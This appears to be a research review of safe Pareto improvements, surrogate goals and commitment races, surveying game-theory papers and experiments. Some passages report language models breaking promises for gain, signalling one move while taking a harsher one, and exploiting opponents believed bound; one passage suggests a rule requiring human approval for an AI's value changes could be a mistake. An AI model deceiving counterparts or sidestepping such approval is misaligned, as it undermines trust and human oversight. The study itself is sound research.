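Ordinary agreements often fail because the two sides disagree about what would happen without one. In Chicken, each driver may expect to go straight while the other swerves, and so expect to gain 1. Neither will then accept a coin toss over who swerves, since that is worth 0 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver may also claim to expect this without believing it. The drivers don't have to resolve their disagreement to accept an SPI, because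 it leaves neither of them worse off, whichever of them is right.

### A dispute over a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without raising an army. If both raise armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

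| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. Both commissions therefore raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war. If neither had an army, the payoffs would be the same as in the table, except that if both demanded the desert, they would each get 1 instead of going to war.

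The parliaments can improve on this by instructing their commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, although it is really worth 1. A parliament could arrange this by paying its commission according to the table. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they have the same reasons to press or refrain. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each gets what it would have got anyway.

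The parliaments don't need to know how likely a war was. In the table's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country gets an average payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. If the commissions were certain to fight, each country would gain 4, and if they were certain not to, neither would gain or lose anything.

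Neither parliament could safely disarm alone, so each makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. If the other parliament doesn't, it tells its commission to demand the desert with an army. A country that departs from the arrangement then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can be an equilibrium of a program game in this way, provided that the original way of playing gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

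### What the delegates have to be like

The proof needs two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and removing such an option doesn't change what they choose. Second, they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs once all such options are removed. Delegates could satisfy both assumptions by following a shared book that recommends a move for each kind of game.

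Schelling's focal points are features of a game's setting that draw players to one equilibrium. They give a reason to doubt that real delegates would play the two games alike, because a demand backed by an army may bring to mind different customs than a demand made by a lone head of state. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. The theorem then still holds, but it no longer covers two games that differ in such context.

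The assumption about bad options is also doubtful if the commissions can make further commitments, delegate again or meet repeatedly. The proof works only if the parliaments' instructions are the last commitments anyone makes, which is a serious restriction in a commitment race, where agents are looking for ways to bind themselves.

An SPI also can't reduce the winner's payoff. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, suppose the delegates always reach one of two outcomes, each worth 4 to one side and 0 to the other, and each side wins half the time, for an average of 2. A different outcome would give both sides 3 for certain, but switching to it is not safe, because it would harm whichever side would have received 4. Likewise, an SPI in Chicken can make the crash less harmful, but a driver who wins by committing first still gets the full payoff.

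### Surrogate goals

The commissions in the desert story have what researchers on AI conflict call a *surrogate goal*. They treat something fairly harmless as if it were what their side really fears, so that conflict falls on the harmless thing instead.

The idea began as a defence against threats. Suppose an extortionist demands 20 from a company and threatens to burn down a warehouse worth 100. Burning it would cost him 10 in effort and risk. If the company pays 80% of the time, it loses 36 on average and he gains 14. Now suppose the company commits itself to caring about a wooden model of the warehouse as much as the warehouse itself, and so to paying just as often when someone threatens the model. Burning the model would cost the extortionist only 9. He therefore threatens the model and gains 14.2 on average, while the company's average loss falls to 16 because it loses only a worthless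 model when it refuses.

The company has to give in to both threats equally often. If it paid only 70% of the time to save the model, the extortionist would gain 11.3 by threatening the model and would go back to threatening the warehouse.

Few people could make themselves care about a wooden model in this way. Developers might be able to give an AI system such a goal, but the extortionist would also have to believe that the system had it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that establishing this seems to require a close view of how the system makes decisions. Surrogate goals therefore depend on the same verification methods as other credible commitments by AI systems.

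### Why start from the original strategies?

Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. The argument shows that a modified instruction is better than the original one, "play this game as well as you can", but not that it is better than every other instruction an agent could give.

Before Bobbesia has decided anything, Aliceland could publish an instruction to demand the desert with an army whatever Bobbesia does. Bobbesia's best response is to refrain, which gives Aliceland 2, compared with an average of 1 from the SPI in the symmetric case. If Aliceland can move first, it has no reason to start from an original strategy that leaves its demand undecided and then improve on it safely.

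Oesterheld and Conitzer had discussed a similar objection to SPIs that need only one side to commit. In their example, two owners each have a robot that works on one of two projects. The first owner's robot always does better by stealing from a resource that the second robot manages, so the second robot guards it tightly. If the first owner forbids theft but has the robot weigh the projects as before, the second robot guards the resource less tightly. Whichever projects the robots choose, the first owner gains one or two units and the second gains one.

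But an owner who alone can commit could also order their robot to work on the project the owner prefers, leaving the other robot to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may have defences against this, such as a sense of fairness or a reputation for resisting coercion. A safe Pareto improvement is then the most the first owner can get. This answer is plausible for people, but in a commitment race each agent expects the others to give way.

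The gap also concerns decisions made years earlier. Someone who expects a surrogate goal to protect their AI system in twenty years might train the system now to bargain harder. The system would then no longer have the original strategy with which the proof compares the SPI. One proposed repair is to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding on any other commitments. A more ambitious repair would be a change that improves on every strategy an agent might start from.

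### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé attempted this in their 2024 paper on safe Pareto improvements in program games. Their players have beliefs about which programs others will submit, and each chooses the program that looks best given those beliefs. These beliefs may be wrong, so the players can clash.

In their example, two people have AI assistants that must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably give way to a program that always insists on one slot. Each then submits a program that insists on their own favourite, and both get 0. Their commitments are incompatible even though each program could have read the other.

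A *renegotiation program* adds a step to an agent's original program. It first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and the other side also has a renegotiation program, each side names an outcome that is better for both. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original programs. Adding this step can't leave an agent worse off if nobody punishes agents for being willing to renegotiate.

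But the agents may still name different outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already described this difficulty, which they call the SPI selection problem. If Aliceland's parliament wants Aliceland to get the desert when a clash ends peacefully, it will want a different SPI from the one Bobbesia wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a parliament could accept whichever SPI the other demands, since any of them is better than war.

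DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found a solution that concedes less. Each program specifies a *set* of acceptable outcomes, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. After a clash worth 0 to both people, the first person's program adds every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first person between 1 and 3. The second person's program does the same with the roles swapped. The two additions overlap only at slot 3, where each person gets 1.

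Each person would get 1 by conceding completely. Slot 3 gives the second person no more than that, so the first person's offer of it doesn't reward the second for holding out. If the first person had also offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each on average, the second would have had a reason to stop accepting slot 1. The announced sets also need to depend on each other. Otherwise, the first person might add slot 3 and end up with it when the second would have accepted something better.

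The main theorem shows that, in any game of this kind, each player either prefers to use a program that guarantees every player a minimum payoff when the others do the same, or is indifferent to doing so. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome.

The theorem assumes that programs that never renegotiate treat a renegotiating program as they would its original version. It also assumes that when one side adds outcomes of the kind just described, the other responds, if at all, only by accepting some of them. Players who would do equally well either way must choose the larger set. The programs must be able to read each other precisely, and the players know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time.

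How much the guarantee is worth depends on what would happen without it. In Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for a driver is to swerve while the other goes straight, so the guarantee replaces a crash, worth −10 to each driver, with an outcome worth −1 to each. The programs could arrange this by agreeing to crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve. Kokotajlo's first AI would get the value of at least four units, because the second can use only six of the ten, while the second would be guaranteed only to do no worse than if it got nothing. In Nash's demand game, where an impasse is worth 0, the guarantee adds nothing, because a player who concedes the whole pie also gets 0.

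DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that whenever the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs will leave them unable to improve on this minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

### A softer clash invites harder demands

If agents know in advance that a clash will do little harm, they may take more risks. In an earlier example, two players split 100 equally if both wait. If only one commits, that player gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both commit, each loses 350. Each player then commits one time in ten and averages 46. Now suppose that 90–10 is the most lopsided deal available and that both players have renegotiation programs. If both commit, each gets 10, the same as a player who waits while the other commits.

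If they still commit one time in ten, their average rises to 49.6. But neither player now has any reason to wait, because committing gets a player 90 instead of 50 if the other waits, and a player gets 10 either way if the other commits. If both commit, they get 10 each, far less than the 46 they averaged when a clash was a disaster.

Schelling saw the danger of stalemate as a deterrent to commitment. An SPI that removes this danger can therefore leave everyone worse off unless it still deters commitment. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which compares programs with their extended versions and doesn't cover the possibility that players who expect renegotiation would choose different original programs.

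DiGiovanni now leads research on SPIs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. The group published an agenda for this work in April 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. The agenda acknowledges the problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Others will join an SPI with an agent only if their joining doesn't encourage it to demand more. The agent could meet this condition by making the same demand whether or not they join. A stricter version would also require that its demand not depend on whether it *expected* them to join. Only the stricter version rules out the rush in the example, since the players there commit more often because of what they expect. The agenda leaves open which version agents would insist on.

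The order of decisions matters here too. If an AI system adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands, a clash would harm its new goal, so it has no reason to demand more than before. If its demands come first, whoever sets them knows that later threats will be harmless, and so has a reason to demand more.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements keep the deterrent in place by scaling all the stakes together. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10.

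Suppose each country expects to send its navy while the other only makes an announcement, and so expects a payoff of almost 5. No outcome is worth more than 7 to the two countries together, so none can give both what they expect, and they can't agree on one. They can still agree to play the game on paper first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their papers at the same time. They promise beforehand to settle the real dispute by a particular lottery for each pair of answers.

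These lotteries can use options that the countries would normally avoid. If both countries claimed the whole seaway, including each other's waters, and only one of them sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. Normally neither would make such a claim, because it does worse than claiming only the disputed part, but the total of 7 is higher than in any outcome they would reach by default. By mixing these options with the usual ones, the countries can turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

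| What the papers say | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for two navies, but their own formula gives −4, which the countries could reach by fighting half the time and sharing control otherwise.)

All differences between payoffs shrink by the same proportion, so a country that knows about the scheme in advance has no new reason to write "navy". Nobody has to adopt false preferences either. An outsider can check afterwards whether the countries kept their promises, so courts or the countries' reputations could enforce the scheme. People could use it without being able to read each other's minds.

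The scheme doesn't work in ordinary Chicken. It can only stretch and shift each driver's payoffs. The outcomes in which one driver wins are already efficient, so each driver's payoffs of 1 and −1 must stay the same. A stretch and shift that doesn't change two different payoffs can't change any others, including the −10 for a crash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this in their 2026 paper by bringing in an outside party. In Chicken, suppose the drivers write down their moves and carry them out unless both have written "straight", in which case both swerve and each pays 10 to an investor. The investor buys the right to these payments before the game. If there is a one in a hundred chance that both drivers will write "straight", the right is worth 0.2, so each driver receives 0.1 in advance. The drivers then face the original payoffs plus 0.1 in every case. In the symmetric equilibrium, they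 never crash and their average payoff rises from −0.1 to 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that SPIs of this type exist in nearly every game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. They also let players destroy some of their own payoffs or pay each other. In tests on randomly generated games, these extensions made SPIs more common and more valuable than earlier methods had, and payments between players helped most. The investor has to estimate how often the drivers will clash, but the drivers don't have to agree on that estimate. Both drivers must also sign before either has committed to anything else, so the scheme doesn't protect against an opponent who has already thrown out the steering wheel.

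### Too early or too late

Timing is one of the main open questions in the 2026 agenda. The 2024 theorem assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously, and an agent that moves first may have less reason to offer renegotiation. If so, AI systems could lose the chance to use SPIs if one commits after another has moved. They could also lose it by committing too early to something that rules out renegotiation.

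Human developers might mistakenly prevent AI systems from using safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). For example, as a precaution, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs anyway, but this is not certain enough to ignore such mistakes.

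Two more conditions concern how agents treat opponents willing to renegotiate. An agent that refuses SPIs might recognise such opponents by some rough sign and demand more from them. And because the 2024 construction offers its minimum to any program that renegotiates, the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional might prevent this, but the agenda provides no formal confirmation yet.

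In June 2026 DiGiovanni sketched a broader model of bargaining in which agents don't have to commit simultaneously or play an equilibrium. Until each knows the other's final program, an agent can make commitments, think and prepare, or open and close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. It may close a channel so that the other can't influence it by committing early, and keep it closed until it can make a more sophisticated commitment, at the risk that the other agent does the same.

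These are largely the choices described in claims 5 and 6. But in this model, learning about the other side is separate from thinking, whereas Kokotajlo's agents may discover a commitment just by thinking. The model also has no payoffs or probabilities, so it doesn't predict how soon agents would commit or how often they would clash. In mid-2026 a further conceptual post was still in draft, and the group wrote that a lack of people was holding the work back.

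### How much of this was new?

Schelling's bargainers already chose delegates whose preferences differed from their own. In the 1980s, economists analysed a similar tactic in business: a firm's owners may reward a manager for sales as well as profit, so that rivals expect tough competition and produce less. In both cases, the principals use their delegates' preferences to gain at someone else's expense, whereas Aliceland and Bobbesia change their delegates' preferences so that both gain, without shifting the balance between them.

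The sociologist Werner Raub came closer in 1990, building on an idea Amartya Sen published in 1974. In Raub's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can give their delegates a preference for cooperating with those who cooperate and defecting against those who defect. Two such delegates have no reason to abandon mutual cooperation. A player who gives a delegate more selfish preferences gains nothing, because the other delegate will then defect. In Raub's model, then, principals already make themselves better off by changing their delegates' preferences.

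But Raub assumed that everyone knows how the original game would end, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments can't predict whether the commissions will fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss his work in an appendix and regard this as the more important of two differences. The other is that Raub's altered preferences also keep the players to the agreement, while the parliaments rely on conditional contracts for that.

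Contract theory had dealt with renegotiation for decades. If a contract is about to produce a result that is bad for both parties, they have a reason to replace it. The prospect of renegotiation often weakens commitment in these models, as when the seller in Schelling's house sale can pay off the third party to the buyer's bet. In a safe Pareto improvement, by contrast, the agents keep their demands and the resulting bargaining power, and change only what happens when those demands are incompatible.

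Schelling described the SPI selection problem, though not by that name, when he remarked that two sides in a stalemate may not agree on how to undo it. The 2024 theorem partly solves that problem. The minimum payoff in the theorem is not new either. In the early 1990s the economist Matthew Rabin proved that players who talk before a game are guaranteed the same minimum if each knows the other's strategy, and that the guarantee fails if they may be mistaken about each other. DiGiovanni and his co-authors restored the guarantee for players who may be mistaken by letting the players' programs read each other, so the new part is how players reach the minimum.

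*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), published in the same year as Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, describes a related device. Players can hand their intended moves to a mediator, which guarantees everyone who does so a better result than if none of them had. With two players, using the mediator is never worse than making the same move directly. But the players have to trust the mediator, whereas the programs in the 2024 paper renegotiate on their own.

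SPIs are nevertheless a new method, with theorems found in neither Schelling nor the literature on demand games. Agents can both benefit from an SPI without first agreeing on how a conflict would end. In commitment races, the method addresses incompatible commitments (claim 3), but it does nothing about the advantage of being first (claim 1) and little about the hurry (claims 2 and 6).

### Before and after the coinage

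Surrogate goals are older than the name "commitment races", which Kokotajlo's post introduced in August 2019. The bibliography of *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) lists Tobias Baumann's essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* as a 2017 work. The research behind the first SPI paper was also under way before the coinage, since Oesterheld and Conitzer thank the audiences of talks in 2017 and May 2019. They mention that Oesterheld did some of the early work at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

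*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* appeared in 2021 and its journal version in October 2022, so the post could have influenced both. But Oesterheld and Conitzer neither cite Kokotajlo nor thank him, though they do cite *The Strategy of Conflict* for its focal points. They set out to address the risk that even brilliant delegates may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and no one in their desert story is rushing to commit.

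The 2024 paper on program games doesn't cite Kokotajlo either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé say they were motivated by the danger that AI systems will fail to coordinate when bargaining for their users. A companion article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, comes closer to claim 4. It warns that if AI systems can inspect each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and so more attractive. It cites a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and others for this point. People can influence each other without being cited, especially in a small field, but there is no sign in the published record that the coinage prompted any of these results.

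The April 2026 agenda makes the connection explicit. It explains the need for SPIs using an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. This is the kind of clash Kokotajlo described. The idea of commitment races thus became a reason to work on SPIs after others had invented them. The agenda also mentions commitment races by name, but as an example of something hard to influence reliably.

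## Have people or AI systems been seen to race for commitments?

The theory predicts races among players who calculate their advantage, but only experiments can show whether anyone behaves this way. The clearest sign of a race would be players binding themselves earlier than they have to and making both sides worse off. Excessive demands and failed talks are weaker evidence, since demand games produce both even when nobody rushes to commit. Still, if talks failed more often once people had better means of commitment, that would support the joint loss in claim 2. Claims 5 and 6 need evidence that players avoid learning about each other or stop thinking early.

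### Twelve euros in Jena

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs of students had €12 to divide. A proposer suggested a split, and a responder set the lowest share they would accept. If the talks failed, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, always against someone new.

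A third of the students played without commitments. For another third, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In the remaining groups, both players committed at the same time, without knowing what the other would demand.

A responder who cares only about money should demand €10, because the proposer can get only €2 without a deal, but no responder did so. Responders who could commit demanded €6.40 on average, and most often exactly €6. Still, by the last rounds, a responder earned an estimated €5.90 when only the responder could commit, compared with €3.60 without commitments. Claim 1, that binding oneself first pays, is therefore correct, but here it brought responders only about half the money.

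Claim 3 suggests that players would often clash when both could commit. Demands for more than half were indeed more common in the early rounds, but by the end almost everyone demanded €5 or €6, and nearly every pair reached a deal. Agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the groups without commitments.

This result counts against the simple prediction that more power to commit leads to more impasse, since here it led to less. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a taste for equal shares can't be the whole explanation, because proposers in the groups without commitments claimed well over half. They think people also respond to how much room the other side leaves them, so a proposer returns the favour when a responder who could have demanded €10 asks for only €6. People who respond this way care about how their options came about, so they are not consequentialists in Kokotajlo's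 sense. His argument therefore doesn't describe these students, though the experiment doesn't refute it for consequentialists.

The experiment also lacked much of what makes a race. Nobody could commit early, because the rules fixed the moment of commitment. Commitments always held, whereas Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model predicts frequent impasse only if commitments sometimes fail. The students also had 16 rounds in which to settle on a custom. Two AI systems that meet once, with a great deal at stake, would be in a situation more like the students' first round than their last.

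### Weaker commitments than people could have had

A player in a race should want its commitment to be firm. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders commit to a minimum offer and choose the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make the minimum fully credible, although proposers conceded more often to those who did.

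In another treatment, responders knew the smallest share the proposer had committed to accepting. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this did not change the responders' own commitments. This result counts against part of claim 5, which relies on agents adapting to every commitment they learn about.

Commitment through a delegate has also worked in the laboratory. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which both proposers and responders gained by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. This supports claim 1 and Schelling's advice on choosing agents.

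There is only weak evidence that one-sided commitment causes talks to fail. In *To Commit or not to Commit*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model of two parties negotiating over a public good, each with private information about its own costs. The model predicts fewer agreements when one side commits in advance. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for motives other than money, though it may still exist.

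### People who choose when to commit or what to know

Some experiments do let people choose their timing. Chlaß and Miettinen mention three, from 2002 and 2006, in which players acting as rival firms decided when to fix their capacity. Fixing it early is a form of commitment, so these games are closer to claim 2 than the bargaining experiments. But players who wait learn what their rival has done, and players can move early without thinking any less.

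Other experiments let people choose how much to learn. In Poulsen and Tan (2025), *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, proposers could find out the minimum the responder would accept, free of charge, before making an offer. Their choice is much like program A's in Chicken. A responder who expects the proposer to look can set a high minimum, and the proposer then does best to meet it.

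*Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013) supports Schelling's claim that ignorance can be a strength. In the experiment, proposers chose between two offers. One always paid the proposer more, but chance determined whether it was also better for the responder. Responders accepted almost anything from a proposer who couldn't have known that the offer was bad for them. Proposers who chose to remain ignorant also tended to gain, especially when responders couldn't be sure that the ignorance was deliberate. But ignorance helped these proposers by giving them an excuse, whereas in a commitment race it is supposed to help by making the other side's commitment useless.

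People also avoid information for reasons that have nothing to do with bargaining power. In *Deliberately ignoring unfairness*, Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues found that 53% of their 1,370 participants chose not to learn whether an offer was unfair. The study tested whether people do this to avoid the urge to punish. A responder known to do this is easier to exploit, so this kind of ignorance gives no protection. An experimenter who sees an agent refuse information therefore still has to find out why.

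### Language models that talk about commitment

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the signal.

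The models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of their games, depending on the model. Payne sees this as support for Schelling's ideas. But the signals weren't binding, so the models could only build a reputation and then use it. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but once the conflict became serious, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only about half the time.

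Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding. If AI systems never gave way, claim 1 would be false of them. But the scenarios encouraged stubbornness. In some of them, backing down could lose a country its allies, and the instructions made one of the leaders inclined to take risks.

The games also showed no sign of a rush to commit. A commitment race would produce bold moves at the start, but half of the 12 games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, partly because it escalated sharply near the end. These games can't refute claim 2, though, because moving early didn't bind anyone.

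Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. This rests largely on three games, one for each model against a copy of itself, and their results differ too much to establish a pattern. The two Claudes, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, but they played all 40 turns. The two Geminis had little credibility and reached nuclear use on turn 1.

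How often a model keeps its word also depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their commitments over ten rounds when every player was the same model. Llama broke its commitments 98% of the time in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but 10% in one about sharing a common resource. In a game about paying for a public good, GPT's rate of breaking commitments fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned models public promises and found that the models readily broke them for gain. These results bear on the half of claim 4 about credibility, because they show that an AI system's announcement alone is poor evidence of what it will do.

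### Language models that face a bound opponent

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for advice in 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, of which 379 have the structure of Chicken. The same model advised both sides of each story. In the Chicken stories, both sides swerved 77% of the time on average, ranging from 27% for Qwen3 8B to 97% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated only 47% of the time. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the prospect of catastrophe deters the models in Chicken. This fits the prediction from demand games that players commit less often when a clash would be worse.

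They then told six of the models that the other party had signed a binding contract, which in Chicken meant a contract to swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 38%, or to 26% when the other party had only sent a message saying it would swerve.

The experimenters told each side that the *other* was committed to swerving but bound neither, so these crashes are not the kind that claim 3 describes. If both contracts had been real, both drivers would have swerved. The result shows that models often exploit an opponent they believe has committed to swerving, as Kokotajlo's "bullies" would. It doesn't show whether they are also "cowards", because none of the contracts committed the opponent to going straight. Adding such a contract would be the simplest way to test claim 1 with language models.

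### Contracts that bind everyone or no one

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* studies agents that can make binding commitments. The agents are programs that learn by trial and error. At each step, every agent proposes its own action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The agents must carry out their proposals if all of them commit; otherwise, each can act as it likes. Agents trained this way earned more in several social dilemmas than agents trained by other methods.

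The experiment addresses the commitment problem, but its design rules out a commitment race. No agent can bind itself alone, so none gains by committing first. Two commitments also can't clash, because a refusal returns the agents to the original game.

The same goes for *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). In that study, language models negotiate a contract before they start to move or trade. A program enforces the contract in some versions, and in another a second language model interprets it as a judge would. The commitments are binding, but the models make them together and at a fixed stage.

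### An experiment that would test claims 5 and 6

The table compares what the main experiments allow their players to do.

| Experiment | Can a player bind itself alone? | Can it choose when? | Can it choose how much to learn first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlaß and Miettinen | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, more or less firmly | No | No |
| Rival firms choosing capacity | Yes | Yes | Only by waiting |
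| Poulsen and Tan | Yes, the responder | No | Yes, the proposer |
| Payne | No | No | No |
| Cobben and colleagues | No | No | No |
| *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* | No | No | No |

No published experiment seems to let AI systems choose when to bind themselves or how much to learn first, though a search could easily miss one in such a new field. The experiments with people test the older part of claim 5, that learning of a commitment can be a disadvantage, but not the newer part, that an agent can learn of one just by thinking. Nobody appears to have tested claim 6 with people or AI systems.

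A small experiment could test claim 6. Two agents divide 100 points. Each chooses to think for zero to ten steps, at no loss of points, and then binds itself to a demand of 40, 50 or 60. As in the earlier example of hasty commitments, a demand made without thought has a 50% chance of being a mistake that leaves both agents with nothing, and each step halves that chance.

In the first version of the game, thinking has no other effect. In the second, an agent that takes more steps than the other also sees the other's demand and can safely take what is left, so the number of steps represents logical time.

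In the first version, both agents should take all ten steps. In the second, an agent that expects the other to take ten steps should take nine and demand 60. It then gets almost 60 points on average, compared with about 50 from an even split. If it expects the other to take nine, it should take eight. The same reasoning continues down to one step, where a quarter of demands are mistakes.

If agents take fewer steps in the second version than in the first, they are giving up knowledge for a better position, as claim 6 predicts. If they take ten steps in both and split the points evenly, much as the students in Jena learned to do, claim 6 doesn't describe them. People could play the same game for comparison.

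The second version reveals the other agent's demand, so it assumes the newer part of claim 5. An experimenter could test that part by giving one language model the full instructions of another and asking it to predict the other's demand, with different limits on how long it may reason. If longer reasoning doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to expect that thinking will weaken such a model's position.

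Cobben and colleagues found that stating the payoffs in numbers made most models more self-interested, so the experimenter should try the game both with and without a story. They also found that a model asked the same question five times gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so the experimenter would learn more from using many different stories than from repeating one. The instructions shouldn't mention commitment races, because the models were probably trained on text about them.

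## How much did the forum discussion use the older literature?

Kokotajlo cites no economist in *The Commitment Races problem*. He uses Chicken, the centipede game, the folk theorem and two bargaining solutions without references, as forum writers often do with textbook ideas. The missing citations don't reveal what he had read, but old forum posts show what other members knew about Schelling.

### Schelling on the forum before 2019

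In May 2010, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, proposed a game-theoretic scheme for making prenuptial agreements less awkward. It linked to *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a recommendation of the book that was on the site by the end of 2009. The recommendation describes the book as one that "many of us have already read". It also includes a first-hand account of escaping a person's threats by blocking their calls and emails, staying away from home and pretending not to have received any messages that got through. Schelling describes a bargainer who gains in the same way by being unable to receive letters.

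In the discussion of the prenuptial scheme, one reader drew from Schelling the rule that whoever precommits first wins, though "not necessarily chronologically", and that if both precommit simultaneously, both lose. The reader's two sentences contain claims 1 and 3 and the part of claim 5 that Schelling had. The discussion probably took place soon after the post about the scheme appeared, about nine years before Kokotajlo's post.

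Another reader asked about a precommitment that applies only if the other person hasn't made one. Someone replied that you would need to know whether they had, and your information might be out of date. The reader then proposed a precommitment that applies only if you have no solid information that the other person has one in effect.

Suppose two drivers in Chicken follow this rule. If each throws out the steering wheel before seeing what the other has done, neither has solid information, so both commitments apply and they crash. If instead each keeps the wheel, and a driver's commitment lapses when he learns of a rival one, driver A can commit first and still lose, because driver B only has to make an unconditional commitment later and tell A about it. So the rule either allows the crash or gives up the advantage of being first. The boomerang protocol avoids this choice by having a register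 record who committed first.

In January 2018 Daniel Filan wrote in *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* that the forum's members were already familiar with the value of being able to commit oneself. He thought they were less familiar with the role of focal points, which they call Schelling points, when bargainers can talk to each other. Schelling noticed that such bargainers settle on round numbers, precedents or a mediator's suggestion more often than logic requires. This part of Schelling's theory applies directly to Kokotajlo's example of two AIs with rival ideas of a fair division. In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI should settle such questions by reasoning about Schelling points and universal principles rather than expected outcomes.

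### The reader of chapter 2

The reader who noticed the resemblance to chapter 2 had only just started Schelling's book, and guessed that the observation was obvious and uninteresting. The reader charitably guessed that Kokotajlo already knew game theorists had covered many of the core ideas, and that he wanted to bring those ideas to LessWrong, show that they might matter for AI risk, and show how they interact with updateless decision theory and *acausal trade* (deals between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other). The reader still thought that the chapter, or other academic game theory, might contain more ideas worth using. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have replied.

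The second aim corresponds roughly to claim 4 and the third to claims 5 and 6, so both fit the post well. The first fits less well because, according to Filan, people on LessWrong already knew the basic point about commitment.

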